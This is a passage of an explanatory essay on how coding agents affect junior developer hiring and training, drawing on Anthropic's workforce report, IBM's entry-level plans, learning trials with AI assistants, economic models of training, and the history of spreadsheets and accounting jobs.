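These are shares of a fast-growing workforce. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the report's statement that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms. Sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, so the technical share of employees fell from 61% to 56%. The next table converts these percentages into numbers per 100 original employees. It assumes that the company exactly tripled and that all the shares changed over the same period, so the results are rough.

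| | Before | After | After, if juniors had stayed at 21% of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Technical staff | 61 | 168 | 168 |
| Junior technical staff | 13 | 24 | 35 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic employs nearly twice as many junior technical staff as before, but a third fewer than it would have if the junior share had stayed the same. Promotions may explain part of the difference, because promoting a junior also lowers that share.

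Anthropic may be hiring more or fewer juniors than before. Because their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, technical hiring would have to triple to keep the number of junior hires the same. If technical hiring only doubled, junior hires fell by a third. A graduate applying in 2026 probably also faced far more competition, since Anthropic had become much better known.

### Why managers wanted fewer juniors

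Wilmers and colleagues' explanation is that agents now do much of the implementation, which leaves human attention as the scarce resource. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that agents' combined working hours overtook employees' in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees personally directed were working six hours for every human hour.

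That ratio is less precise than it sounds. According to Token Runner, it compares the running time of agent sessions with an assumed 40-hour week for each employee. It excludes only waits longer than 30 minutes, so it may include many shorter ones. Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person to respond.

In the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) cites the report's estimate that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read everything that agents write in a week, and points out that a week has only 168. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours comes to about 6.4 million words. Engineers therefore have to decide which parts to check and find other ways to catch mistakes in the rest. For example, they write specifications for groups of agents or have one agent review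 another's work. Such "meta-work" rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22% the following spring.

When senior engineers' attention is scarce, juniors cost an employer more, even if their salaries stay the same. If a new junior needs five hours of a senior engineer's help each week, that help used to take the place of five hours' worth of code. If the senior can now produce eight times as much per hour by directing agents, it takes the place of 40 hours' worth. The junior can use agents too. If they produce two hours' worth of code per hour, they add 70 hours' worth in a 35-hour week and are still worth having. If half of that code is unusable, they add only 35 and aren't. These figures are invented, but they show why a manager might care more about how much help applicants will need than about how well they write code.

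Anthropic's managers seem to have changed what they look for. Wilmers and colleagues analyzed interviewers' scorecards for thousands of employees hired since 2024. For technical jobs, interviewers wrote more about autonomy and judgment and relatively less about expertise in a particular field. The share of assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15%. An employee quoted by Hochstein recalls how much AI helped performance engineers, who make programs run faster, and says it "basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

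Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the same change in an interview with the magazine Reason, saying the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Clark was talking about how much experienced people can achieve, and they don't necessarily earn more as a result.

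His emphasis on experience is compatible with interviewers' declining interest in expertise, because an engineer can have good judgment about which experiment is worth running without specializing in the tools it needs. One hiring manager expected AI to remain better in some fields than in others, and wanted people who could move between them. This is mixed news for mid-level developers. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's new technical jobs are concentrated at the middle-to-senior and expert levels. But a developer who has spent five years mastering one programming framework may find that specialty less valuable than it used to be.

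People who already work at Anthropic have more protection than applicants. When AI took over writing short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai, the design team that had written them began writing prompts and tests for Claude. In 2026, employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Anthropic also gives staff shares and tracks which jobs AI might disrupt. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that "employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

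### Were agents the cause?

The timing suggests a link between agents and the decline in junior hiring. Junior job postings fell especially sharply after December 2025. In January, core technical teams began discussing lower demand for juniors, and by April engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. However, postings began to fall before agents' total hours passed those of employees. Heavy users in the core teams may already have noticed what agents could do. Managers may also have been planning ahead, since a graduate recruited in January might not be much help until summer, and they expected better agents by then.

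The managers' own explanations are more direct evidence. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers reported hiring less because of AI. A majority said AI had led them to hire for different skills. AI therefore seems to have affected whom Anthropic's managers hired more than how many.

The number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles where employees used Claude for more complex work. A company-wide hiring policy wouldn't obviously explain this difference, but the difficulty of some research jobs could. People in those jobs may give Claude harder problems, and their managers may always have preferred experienced recruits.

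The evidence that agents raised output is stronger than the evidence about hiring. Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who had not yet done so. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters' commits showed a statistically significant increase. Across the company, commits per engineer rose to five times the level of six months earlier.

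The researchers also found no significant difference between handwritten and agent-produced code in how much was deleted or reversed within 90 days. They compared code that the same employee had produced both ways, in the same month and the same part of the program. The result doesn't rule out slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to change after a year. Wilmers and colleagues warn that more code need not mean better code or more business, and that employees did not adopt the tools at random. An engineer might start using an agent just as a project with a lot of routine coding begins. In other companies' data, commits have risen much faster than finished software.

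Hochstein raises a different objection. The report treats agents waiting for a person as a problem, but he found no discussion of whether keeping them busy matters to the business. An idle agent doesn't draw a salary, and if Anthropic's engineers already produce more code than the company can use, the engineers' attention limits how much the agents write but not necessarily what the company achieves.

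Anthropic's growth is another reason to hire experienced people. If a company triples in a year, at least two thirds of its employees have been there for less than a year. Few people know its systems well enough to teach a beginner, so managers have good reason to prefer recruits who can work alone, whether or not they use AI. Anthropic's prestige also helps it attract senior engineers who would turn down most employers. A regional bank might also prefer someone with fifteen years' experience but have to settle for a graduate.

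Anthropic also sells the agents whose effects it is studying, and its customers may see fivefold growth in code as a reason to buy more of them. It has less to gain from publicizing that it hires relatively few juniors, and its employment records are better evidence than an executive's impressions. The numbers are probably about right, but the company had an interest in attributing them to its product.

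However, Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the report, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment in June was 4.2%. National unemployment is a poor measure of how junior developers are faring, because they are a tiny part of the workforce. Still, the national evidence is a good reason not to assume that other employers have made the same changes as Anthropic.

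### What Anthropic's customers said

Three of the report's four authors also worked on Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a study of other companies. It drew on 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude, from long-established manufacturers and law firms to startups. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. The interviews covered all kinds of work, not only programming.

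Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, explains that most of these cuts were at companies planning to grow without hiring the extra people they would once have needed. About a third came from companies that didn't replace people who resigned. Unfilled vacancies are easy to verify, but managers can only guess how many people they would have hired without AI. One startup said it would need four times as many employees without AI. It might not have been able to afford them, in which case AI let it do more work without reducing its hiring.

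Some of the cuts were close to programming. One company decided to do without junior analysts because its executives could use AI to write their own database queries. A Chinese summary of the study, 虎嗅's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), adds that nine companies had cut back on outsourcing, including software development. Interviews with companies that buy AI tools may miss some affected jobs, because a company can truthfully report no layoffs even if its contractor lays off programmers or stops hiring them.

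Other interviews support the argument about attention. Some heavy users sent colleagues long AI-written documents that took far longer to understand than to produce. One was seven pages of instructions for an IT team. One executive called a mediocre engineer with AI a public menace.

The companies also had trouble replacing programmers with people who had never programmed. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the costs. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, however, built a program to monitor filtration rates. As more employees build their own software, companies have to decide who will maintain it, which could create some work for developers.

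Neely calls these interviews "a signal rather than a census", because Anthropic was interviewing its own customers. Companies that find AI useful are more likely to buy it and talk about it, so two thirds is probably too high for employers in general. Outside the study, the finance chief of ServiceNow, a large software company, told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". That too is a statement about hiring, not a count, and investors generally like to hear about lower costs.

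### IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring

Some employers have instead announced more entry-level hiring. In February 2026, IBM's chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers (Fortune, 2026). IBM describes openings in software, consulting, infrastructure and marketing.

LaMoreaux's main reason was the supply of experienced staff. If IBM stopped hiring beginners, she said, in three to five years "there's no pipeline; the well simply dries up." She also predicted that the most successful companies over that period would be those that had increased their commitment to entry-level hiring. The need for experienced staff later is a reason to employ juniors even if their first year of work isn't worth their salary, but the investment is riskier for a company whose juniors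 leave as soon as they have learned the job.

In Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), she says that AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, and that IBM has to rewrite them. According to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*, IBM's junior developers now code less and spend more time with clients.

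IBM and Anthropic both think AI can do much of the routine work they used to give juniors. IBM says it has found other work for juniors. This may be easier for a company with a large consulting business, which needs people to visit clients, find out what they need and explain what the software does. Anthropic's technical teams may have less such work to give beginners.

It isn't clear whether IBM carried out its 2026 plan to triple entry-level hiring. PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* reports that the company declined to disclose specific figures, so outsiders don't know what number it planned to triple. A company that had cut graduate hiring from 1,000 a year to 300 could triple it and still hire only 900. IBM's plans have also changed before. In 2023, its chief executive expected to pause hiring for thousands of jobs that AI could replace, but that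 was also a plan and doesn't show how many people IBM went on to hire.

IBM was at least looking for junior programmers. In *Entry Level Software Developer 2026*, on a job site for students at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, it advertised for back-end, front-end and data science developers. They would design, develop and maintain software components, working with designers, engineers and product managers. This sounds much like a traditional programming job, with little sign of the shift toward clients. But applications closed on February 12, the same week as LaMoreaux's announcement, so IBM may have written the advertisement before it finished revising its junior jobs.

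## Whether juniors still learn to become senior developers

IBM hires beginners mainly because they will be its experienced staff in a few years. That works only if juniors who write much of their code with AI still learn what seniors know, and if employers keep paying them during the years it takes to learn it.

### Learning a new library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could read their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

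Developers who had used AI did worse on the quiz (p = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the 4.15-point gap in the paper equals about 15 percentage points. AI also didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The average times were about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 developers without it did not.

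The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. Checking an agent's code also consists largely of finding errors.

Few of these developers were juniors. Only four had one to three years' experience and 29 had seven or more, so the result applies at least as much to a mid-level developer learning a new tool as to a graduate in a first job.

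Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
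| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but people chose their own way of working, and those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. The 86% also comes from just two people.

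The session took about an hour, and the instructions were to finish as fast as possible. A junior who spends months on the same program has many more chances to learn how it works, though work deadlines can also discourage questions.

### Later trials with students

Two later trials found a similar loss among students. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computing students, mostly first-years, three short exercises in C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the exercises, and those who could only search the web scored 69%. When the students later answered questions about the work from memory, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group forgot no faster, so it had apparently learned less at the start.

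In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had a coding agent that edited their code directly, and others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent users built a more accurate game in less time but understood their own code much less well (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from a better game. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

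With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood less of it. An employer who judges juniors by their finished code could therefore miss this gap in understanding, which matters when someone later has to change the code.

Other trials had different results. Bergh and colleagues cite an earlier one in which AI helped beginners write better Python without significantly affecting what they remembered a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews studies from several subjects, including one of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained after a week. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text for them lost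 their gains when they no longer had it.

Fan concludes that the effect on learning ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, and seems to depend on how much of the thinking the learner still does. The evidence leans toward programmers learning less when they hand over the coding. But no trial has followed junior developers for the several years it takes to become senior. The closest thing to long-run evidence comes from programming contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer contestants shifted toward a style of practice consistent with relying on AI. According to Fan, that style was associated with smaller gains in skill when contestants seemed to use AI in place of their own effort. These data can't establish that AI was the cause.

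### Interviews in South Korea and Brazil

Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026 about how beginners now learn the job. Six were seniors with at least six years' experience, and eight were "juniors", meaning students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. The main finding, which Yu and Moon call absorption, is that seniors now use AI to do small tasks they would once have passed to juniors. Beginners then lose the chance to struggle with a real but harmless problem. Yu and Moon also describe AI use as so normal in university courses that students have little real choice about it.

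*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) draws on interviews with five interns and eight junior developers in Brazil, all of whom used AI at work. They decided whether to use it mainly by asking whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." Using AI only for familiar work is a sensible way to avoid mistakes, and it leaves juniors to do the unfamiliar work that teaches them most. But they can check code only after learning how it should work, and Bastos and Ribeiro argue that AI encourages shallow learning, which makes it harder to develop the judgment that employers increasingly want. Some participants guarded against this by asking for explanations, refusing code they didn't understand or practicing without AI.

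Interviews can reveal how people decide when to use AI and what they feel they are missing, but not how common these experiences are or how much anyone learned. Both samples came largely from the researchers' own contacts. In the Korean study, only the six seniors could give direct accounts of junior tasks disappearing from workplaces. The Brazilian study leaves out anyone who failed to find a job.

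The trials give some reason to believe juniors who say they learn less with AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants without AI reported learning more and did learn more. Balepur and colleagues' agent users knew they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, so knowing about the loss may not be enough to change how people work.

### How juniors pay for their training

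Learning on the job costs an employer money because seniors spend time teaching. A beginner usually can't pay for the training in cash, and a promise to pay later is hard to enforce. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains the usual solution, in which juniors do simple work for less than it is worth. A law firm, for instance, can bill clients for a new lawyer's contract reviews while the lawyer learns.

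In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) modeled what happens to this exchange when AI can do the simple work. AI reduces what a beginner can offer, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it altogether.

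A simplified version of the exchange shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained developer produces *Y* a year beyond a basic wage, and the employer keeps everything a junior produces beyond that wage during training. The junior can leave at any time and earn the full value of what they already know. The employer therefore has to teach gradually, so that the junior always has more to gain by staying. If money a year from now is worth less than money today by a discount rate *r*, a junior with *t* years of training left will stay as long as their current output is no more than *Y* × e^(−*rt*). Over *T* years of training, the junior's work is then worth

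*T* × *Y* × e^(−*rT*)

to the employer in today's money. Longer training gives the employer more years of cheap work, but the junior has to start at a lower level. The value is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, which means that the junior starts at *Y*/e, or about 37% of a trained developer's output.

Suppose AI can do any work worth up to *a* a year at almost no cost. If *a* is below *Y*/e, the junior's planned starting level is still above what AI can do, and the exchange can continue. If *a* is higher, the employer has to immediately teach the junior enough to outperform AI. That leaves less knowledge to trade for work, so training lasts only ln(*Y*/*a*)/*r* years. The table uses invented figures and a 20% discount rate.

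| Situation | Novice who just beats AI (*a*) | Trained developer (*Y*) | Ratio | Length of training | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $200,000 | – | 5 years | $368,000 |
| AI does simple work | $100,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
| AI does most work | $150,000 | $200,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 years | $216,000 |
| AI does more, and experts gain | $150,000 | $300,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
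| AI does more, and experts gain a lot | $150,000 | $450,000 | 3.0 | 5 years | $828,000 |

If teaching a junior takes $250,000 of seniors' time, training stops being worthwhile only in the third row. In the fourth row, the ratio is well below e, but training is more profitable than before AI because trained developers produce much more. Training is therefore not guaranteed when the ratio is below e, but it may still continue.

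The model fits law firms better than software companies. Many junior developers earn good salaries from the start, and some may cost more than they produce in their first year, so their employers were already relying on them to stay. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for programmers, and agents push it in both directions. Agents raise *a* because they can finish more work alone, but they also raise *Y* because they let an experienced engineer direct several projects at once.

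### Why companies may train too few people

Even when training is worthwhile for the industry, a single company may not want to pay for it. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* argues that AI makes this worse by removing the junior work that used to cover the cost of training.

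Suppose training a junior costs a company $80,000 more than the junior's work is worth. Once trained, the developer is worth $50,000 a year more than an untrained recruit. If the company could keep that benefit for three years, it would gain $70,000. But a rival that spent nothing on training can offer the developer a $45,000 raise. If the company matches the offer, it keeps only $5,000 a year, too little to recover the $80,000 in three years. When juniors' routine work was worth enough to cover the cost of training them, the company lost no money on that training if they left.

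Juniors could pay for their own training by accepting lower salaries, but payroll records show little sign that starting pay has fallen. Some employers instead hire developers trained elsewhere. Silicon Continent quotes a New York Times column in which a technology executive said his company no longer hired software engineers below mid-level. This practice raises current demand for mid-level developers without training more of them.

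In a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American economics research organization, Friebel and colleagues model how this could affect graduates of different years. In the basic version of their model, a company can always hire seniors from elsewhere, so the number of juniors it employs this year doesn't affect its own future profits. No company therefore has a reason to worry about the total supply of seniors, even though they all draw on it.

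In the earlier example based on this model, a 50% rise in productivity immediately cuts junior jobs from twenty to about three. If departure and promotion rates stay the same, junior jobs recover to eight after one year, eleven after two, and eventually about thirteen. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter during the freeze a "lost cohort". Those who enter a few years later benefit from the shortage of seniors that the freeze created. The recovery would be slower if companies took time to notice the shortage, and wouldn't happen at all if AI had also taken over the seniors' work.

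Companies have more reason to train juniors when experience with their own systems matters. In another version of the model, seniors promoted from within are more productive than outsiders, so companies fill senior jobs only from their own staff. A hiring freeze then reduces the company's own value later. This could apply more to a bank with forty-year-old software than to a startup using standard tools.

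The number of junior jobs may also not fully measure how much training juniors get. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how technology can change which experts novices work under. With such a change, the next generation could learn less even if just as many people get entry-level jobs.

Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, gave recruiters at over 2,800 Swiss firms hypothetical cases in which AI would automate part of an occupation. The recruiters planned fewer training places, especially when AI would take over more tasks or arrive sooner. More than two-thirds of the average cut reflected lower demand for the occupation as a whole. The rest came from firms reducing training while they still needed trained specialists. That share was substantially larger in occupations highly exposed to AI, so it may be larger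 for programming too. But these were plans for hypothetical cases, and evidence on what employers actually do is mixed.

Muehlemann found in *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training* that sustained AI adoption was associated with a 14% increase in new apprenticeships at German firms that already trained people. The data cover many occupations from 2019 to 2023, mostly before generative AI, so they provide little evidence about coding agents.

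### Can AI do the teaching?

If AI can teach juniors well, seniors would need to spend less time training them, and employers would lose less when juniors leave. Fan describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students that shows how much the tool's design can matter. Students with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam results.

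Some students have learned more with AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which a ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than its comparison group on an orthopedics exam taken without AI. In programming, *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested its own learning system on 54 learners. The system combines a language model with a place to write, run and debug code, and learners who used it improved more than those who used a plain chatbot or an AI teacher using the same model. Each group had fewer than twenty people, though, and because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether the system works better than ordinary practice.

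These tools are designed to teach, while employers buy coding agents to get work done. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two with SHIELD, a system that turns a coding agent's reasoning into short lessons for the developer. The idea is plausible, but lessons take time, and an employer under pressure to release software may want the junior to start the next task instead.

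### A shorter path, or fewer seniors

Juniors may also need to learn less than before. Someone who can rely on an AI agent for syntax could spend the time on design and on how users work, and reach senior level sooner. In customer support, workers with two months' experience and an AI assistant performed as well as workers without one who had more than six months' experience. But they were measured while using the assistant, and in most of the programming trials, performance with AI overstated what people could do or remember without it. Juniors may never have to work without AI, but they will have to notice when it is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging.

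A shorter path to becoming a senior developer would help the juniors who get hired, but it wouldn't restore the number of junior jobs. Friebel and colleagues' model implies that it would reduce the number, because a company needs fewer trainees when they qualify faster.

Employers may need far fewer senior developers by the time today's juniors are ready for the role. By November 2026, the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, and someone who starts a first job now may not become senior until around 2033. Most of the cuts the Swiss recruiters planned came from lower expected demand for the occupation, which suggests that employers already consider this possibility. But agents have so far increased the need for people who can specify and review work, and large companies that bought Copilot did not detectably reduce their hiring of experienced engineers.

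Uncertainty about whether developers' skills will keep their value is a reason to train fewer juniors. In the example where training costs $80,000, the trained developer brings in an extra $150,000 over three years. Even a company that never lost anyone to a rival would train juniors only if it saw at least a 53% chance that their skills would still be worth that much. If many companies judge the chance to be lower and are wrong, they will all be short of senior developers at the same time, and new recruits will need years to fill the gap.

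## What spreadsheets and earlier programming tools did to jobs

People who expect developers' skills to keep their value often argue that earlier tools also made calculation or programming much cheaper, and that employment grew because people wanted more of it. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) summarizes a version of this argument by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal, who pointed out that software employment was at a record high. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans writes that after a century of calculating machines, mainframes and spreadsheets, the number of accountants "kept going up".

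Accounting is a useful test case because spreadsheets took over arithmetic that companies used to pay clerks to do, much as coding agents now take over routine programming.

### One change to a paper budget

Before 1979, a spreadsheet was a wide sheet of ruled paper. The table shows part of a shop's budget, with invented figures in dollars. Sales grow 10% a month, stock costs 60% of sales, and the rent is fixed. The owner then raises the forecast for January sales from 10,000 to 12,000.

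| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10,000 → 12,000 | 11,000 → 13,200 | 12,100 → 14,520 |
| Cost of stock | 6,000 → 7,200 | 6,600 → 7,920 | 7,260 → 8,712 |
| Rent | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Profit | 1,000 → 1,800 | 1,400 → 2,280 | 1,840 → 2,808 |
| Profit so far this year | 1,000 → 1,800 | 2,400 → 4,080 | 4,240 → 6,888 |

The new forecast changes eleven other figures over three months and 47 over a full year. On paper, someone had to erase and rework each one. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant, told Goldstein that one small change could take a day (*How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, 2015).

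VisiCalc, which went on sale in October 1979, stored the formula behind each figure as well as the figure. When the user typed in a new number, the program recalculated the rest in seconds. Lotus 1-2-3 replaced VisiCalc as the most popular spreadsheet in the 1980s, and Microsoft Excel later replaced Lotus.

Managers could then afford to ask many more questions, such as what would happen if the shop hired another assistant or cut its prices a little. According to Goldstein, spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but accountants became more valuable because they could answer such questions cheaply.

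### Clerks, accountants and analysts

Official US figures mostly support Goldstein's description until about 2019. Accounting clerks record transactions, check them against bank statements and look for discrepancies. Accountants and auditors prepare and examine whole sets of accounts, and usually have a degree.

| Group | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1980–2018 | 1,620,000 | 1,110,000 | −32% |
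| Accountants and auditors | 1990–2000 | 1,488,000 | 1,763,000 | +18% |
| Other financial specialists, including financial analysts | 1990–2000 | 934,000 | 1,141,000 | +22% |
| Clerks, full-time employees | 2000–2019 | 1,112,000 | 657,000 | −41% |
| Accountants, full-time employees | 2000–2019 | 1,292,000 | 1,683,000 | +30% |
| Clerks, full-time employees | 2019–2025 | 657,000 | 890,000 | +35% |
| Accountants, full-time employees | 2019–2025 | 1,683,000 | 1,454,000 | −14% |

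*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) provides the long series for clerks, based on census and similar survey data. The figures for the 1990s come from the Census Bureau. The full-time figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series for clerks and its separate series for male and female accountants, all based on a household survey. These figures leave out part-time and self-employed bookkeepers, so they can't be joined to the longer series.

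Smaller occupations, such as financial analysts, are hard to trace back to VisiCalc because the survey changed its list of occupations in January 2003. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* calls this "a complete break in comparability". Within the 1990s, the group that includes financial analysts grew only slightly faster than accountants. The number of management analysts, who advise organizations on how to run better, nearly doubled from 285,000 to 556,000.

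The number of accountants was also growing long before the spreadsheet. US censuses counted about 39,000 accountants and auditors in 1910 and 1.8 million in 2000, and their share of the workforce grew steadily in between. Tax law, financial regulation and larger companies created work for them. Evans similarly notes that hiring of certified public accountants surged at one point because new rules required more accounting. The spreadsheet probably helped accountants, but these figures don't measure how much.

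Since 2019, the two trends have reversed in the full-time data, with 233,000 more clerks and 229,000 fewer accountants. The similar sizes of these changes may be a coincidence, or people doing similar work may now report a different job title. But other counts also show fewer accountants. Data USA's *Accountants & auditors* gives 1.93 million in 2014 and 1.71 million in 2024, so Evans's statement no longer holds.

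The reason for this decline isn't clear. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports that employers can't find enough accountants, which suggests that too few people want the job. But Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that the share of business graduates who majored in accounting had been falling since about 2015, and suggest that students may be responding to weaker demand for accountants' work. If they are right, accounting may be following the same pattern as cotton cloth, where cheaper production first raised employment and later reduced it.

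### The 400,000 clerks and 600,000 accountants

Articles about AI often repeat the claim that the spreadsheet eliminated 400,000 clerks' jobs and created 600,000 for accountants. The economist Tim Harford gives these figures in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* and credits the NPR podcast Planet Money. They probably come from its episode on spreadsheets, which first ran in 2015 and appears on the site of WUSF, a Florida radio station, as *Episode 606* (2017). Goldstein, who worked on Planet Money, told the same story on NPR in 2015 without the figures. Harford also gives the figures, for the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, in a passage Naughton quotes in *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*.

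A loss of 400,000 clerks by 2014 is plausible, since Autor and Thompson's data show a loss of about 510,000 by 2018. A gain of 600,000 accountants between 1980 and 2014 is also plausible. With 1.93 million accountants counted in 2014, it implies 1.33 million in 1980, which is consistent with the 1.49 million in the 1990 census.

But companies also bought accounting packages and databases in those years, which replaced clerks too, so spreadsheets caused only some of these job losses. The workforce also grew by more than half, so without automation there would probably have been far more clerks in 2014 than in 1980. The number of clerks' jobs lost to software could therefore be well above 400,000.

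The net gain of 200,000 jobs is also weak evidence of how clerks fared. A bookkeeper without a degree couldn't easily move into an accountant's job, and a school leaver had fewer chances to start as a clerk in 1995 than in 1975.

### Programs that no programmer wrote

Spreadsheets also took some work from programmers. In large companies in the 1970s, a data-processing department ran the mainframe, and its programmers wrote the reports other departments asked for. Dan Bricklin invented VisiCalc while at Harvard Business School. Pocket's *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* recounts that his teachers couldn't see why a manager would make a spreadsheet when secretaries, accountants and the data-processing staff could do it.

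Before the spreadsheet, a sales manager who wanted to know each region's sales as a percentage of its target might have filled in a request and waited for a programmer. With Lotus 1-2-3, the manager could type in twenty numbers and a formula. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Microsoft added the Visual Basic programming language to Excel in 1994, and users could eventually build fully automated applications with it.

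No study seems to have isolated the effect of spreadsheets on programmers' jobs. The number of programmers grew from more than 300,000 in 1980 to a peak of more than 700,000 in the early 2000s (Fortune, 2025). But cheap personal computers were creating demand for all kinds of software, so employment could have grown that much even if spreadsheets had taken away a good deal of work.

Spreadsheets may have taken fairly little work from programmers. Many requests for small reports would never have reached the top of a programmer's list, so a manager who built one in Lotus often wasn't replacing paid work. Some homemade spreadsheets also grew until dozens of people depended on them, and the company then needed a programmer to build a proper system. Mistakes could be expensive too. Harford describes how JP Morgan lost $6 billion, partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead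 of their average.

Accountants who now write scripts with a coding agent are in a similar position to that sales manager. The spreadsheet, however, was good at a narrow kind of programming, arithmetic on a grid. Nobody could use it to build an online shop's checkout page and payment system, so it could not do most of a programmer's job.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson offer an explanation of why the same technology can help one occupation and hurt another. They compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over a lot of routine work in both occupations, but the work that remained was very different between the two.

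| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took over | Simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder tasks, such as working out prices |
| What remained | Solving problems that need training | Counting, weighing and stocking goods |
| Jobs, 1980 → 2018 | 1.62 million → 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million → 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Typical hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 → $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 → $12.43 (−13%) |

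Their model assumes that people can do any task up to their own level of expertise and none above it. It also assumes that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't.

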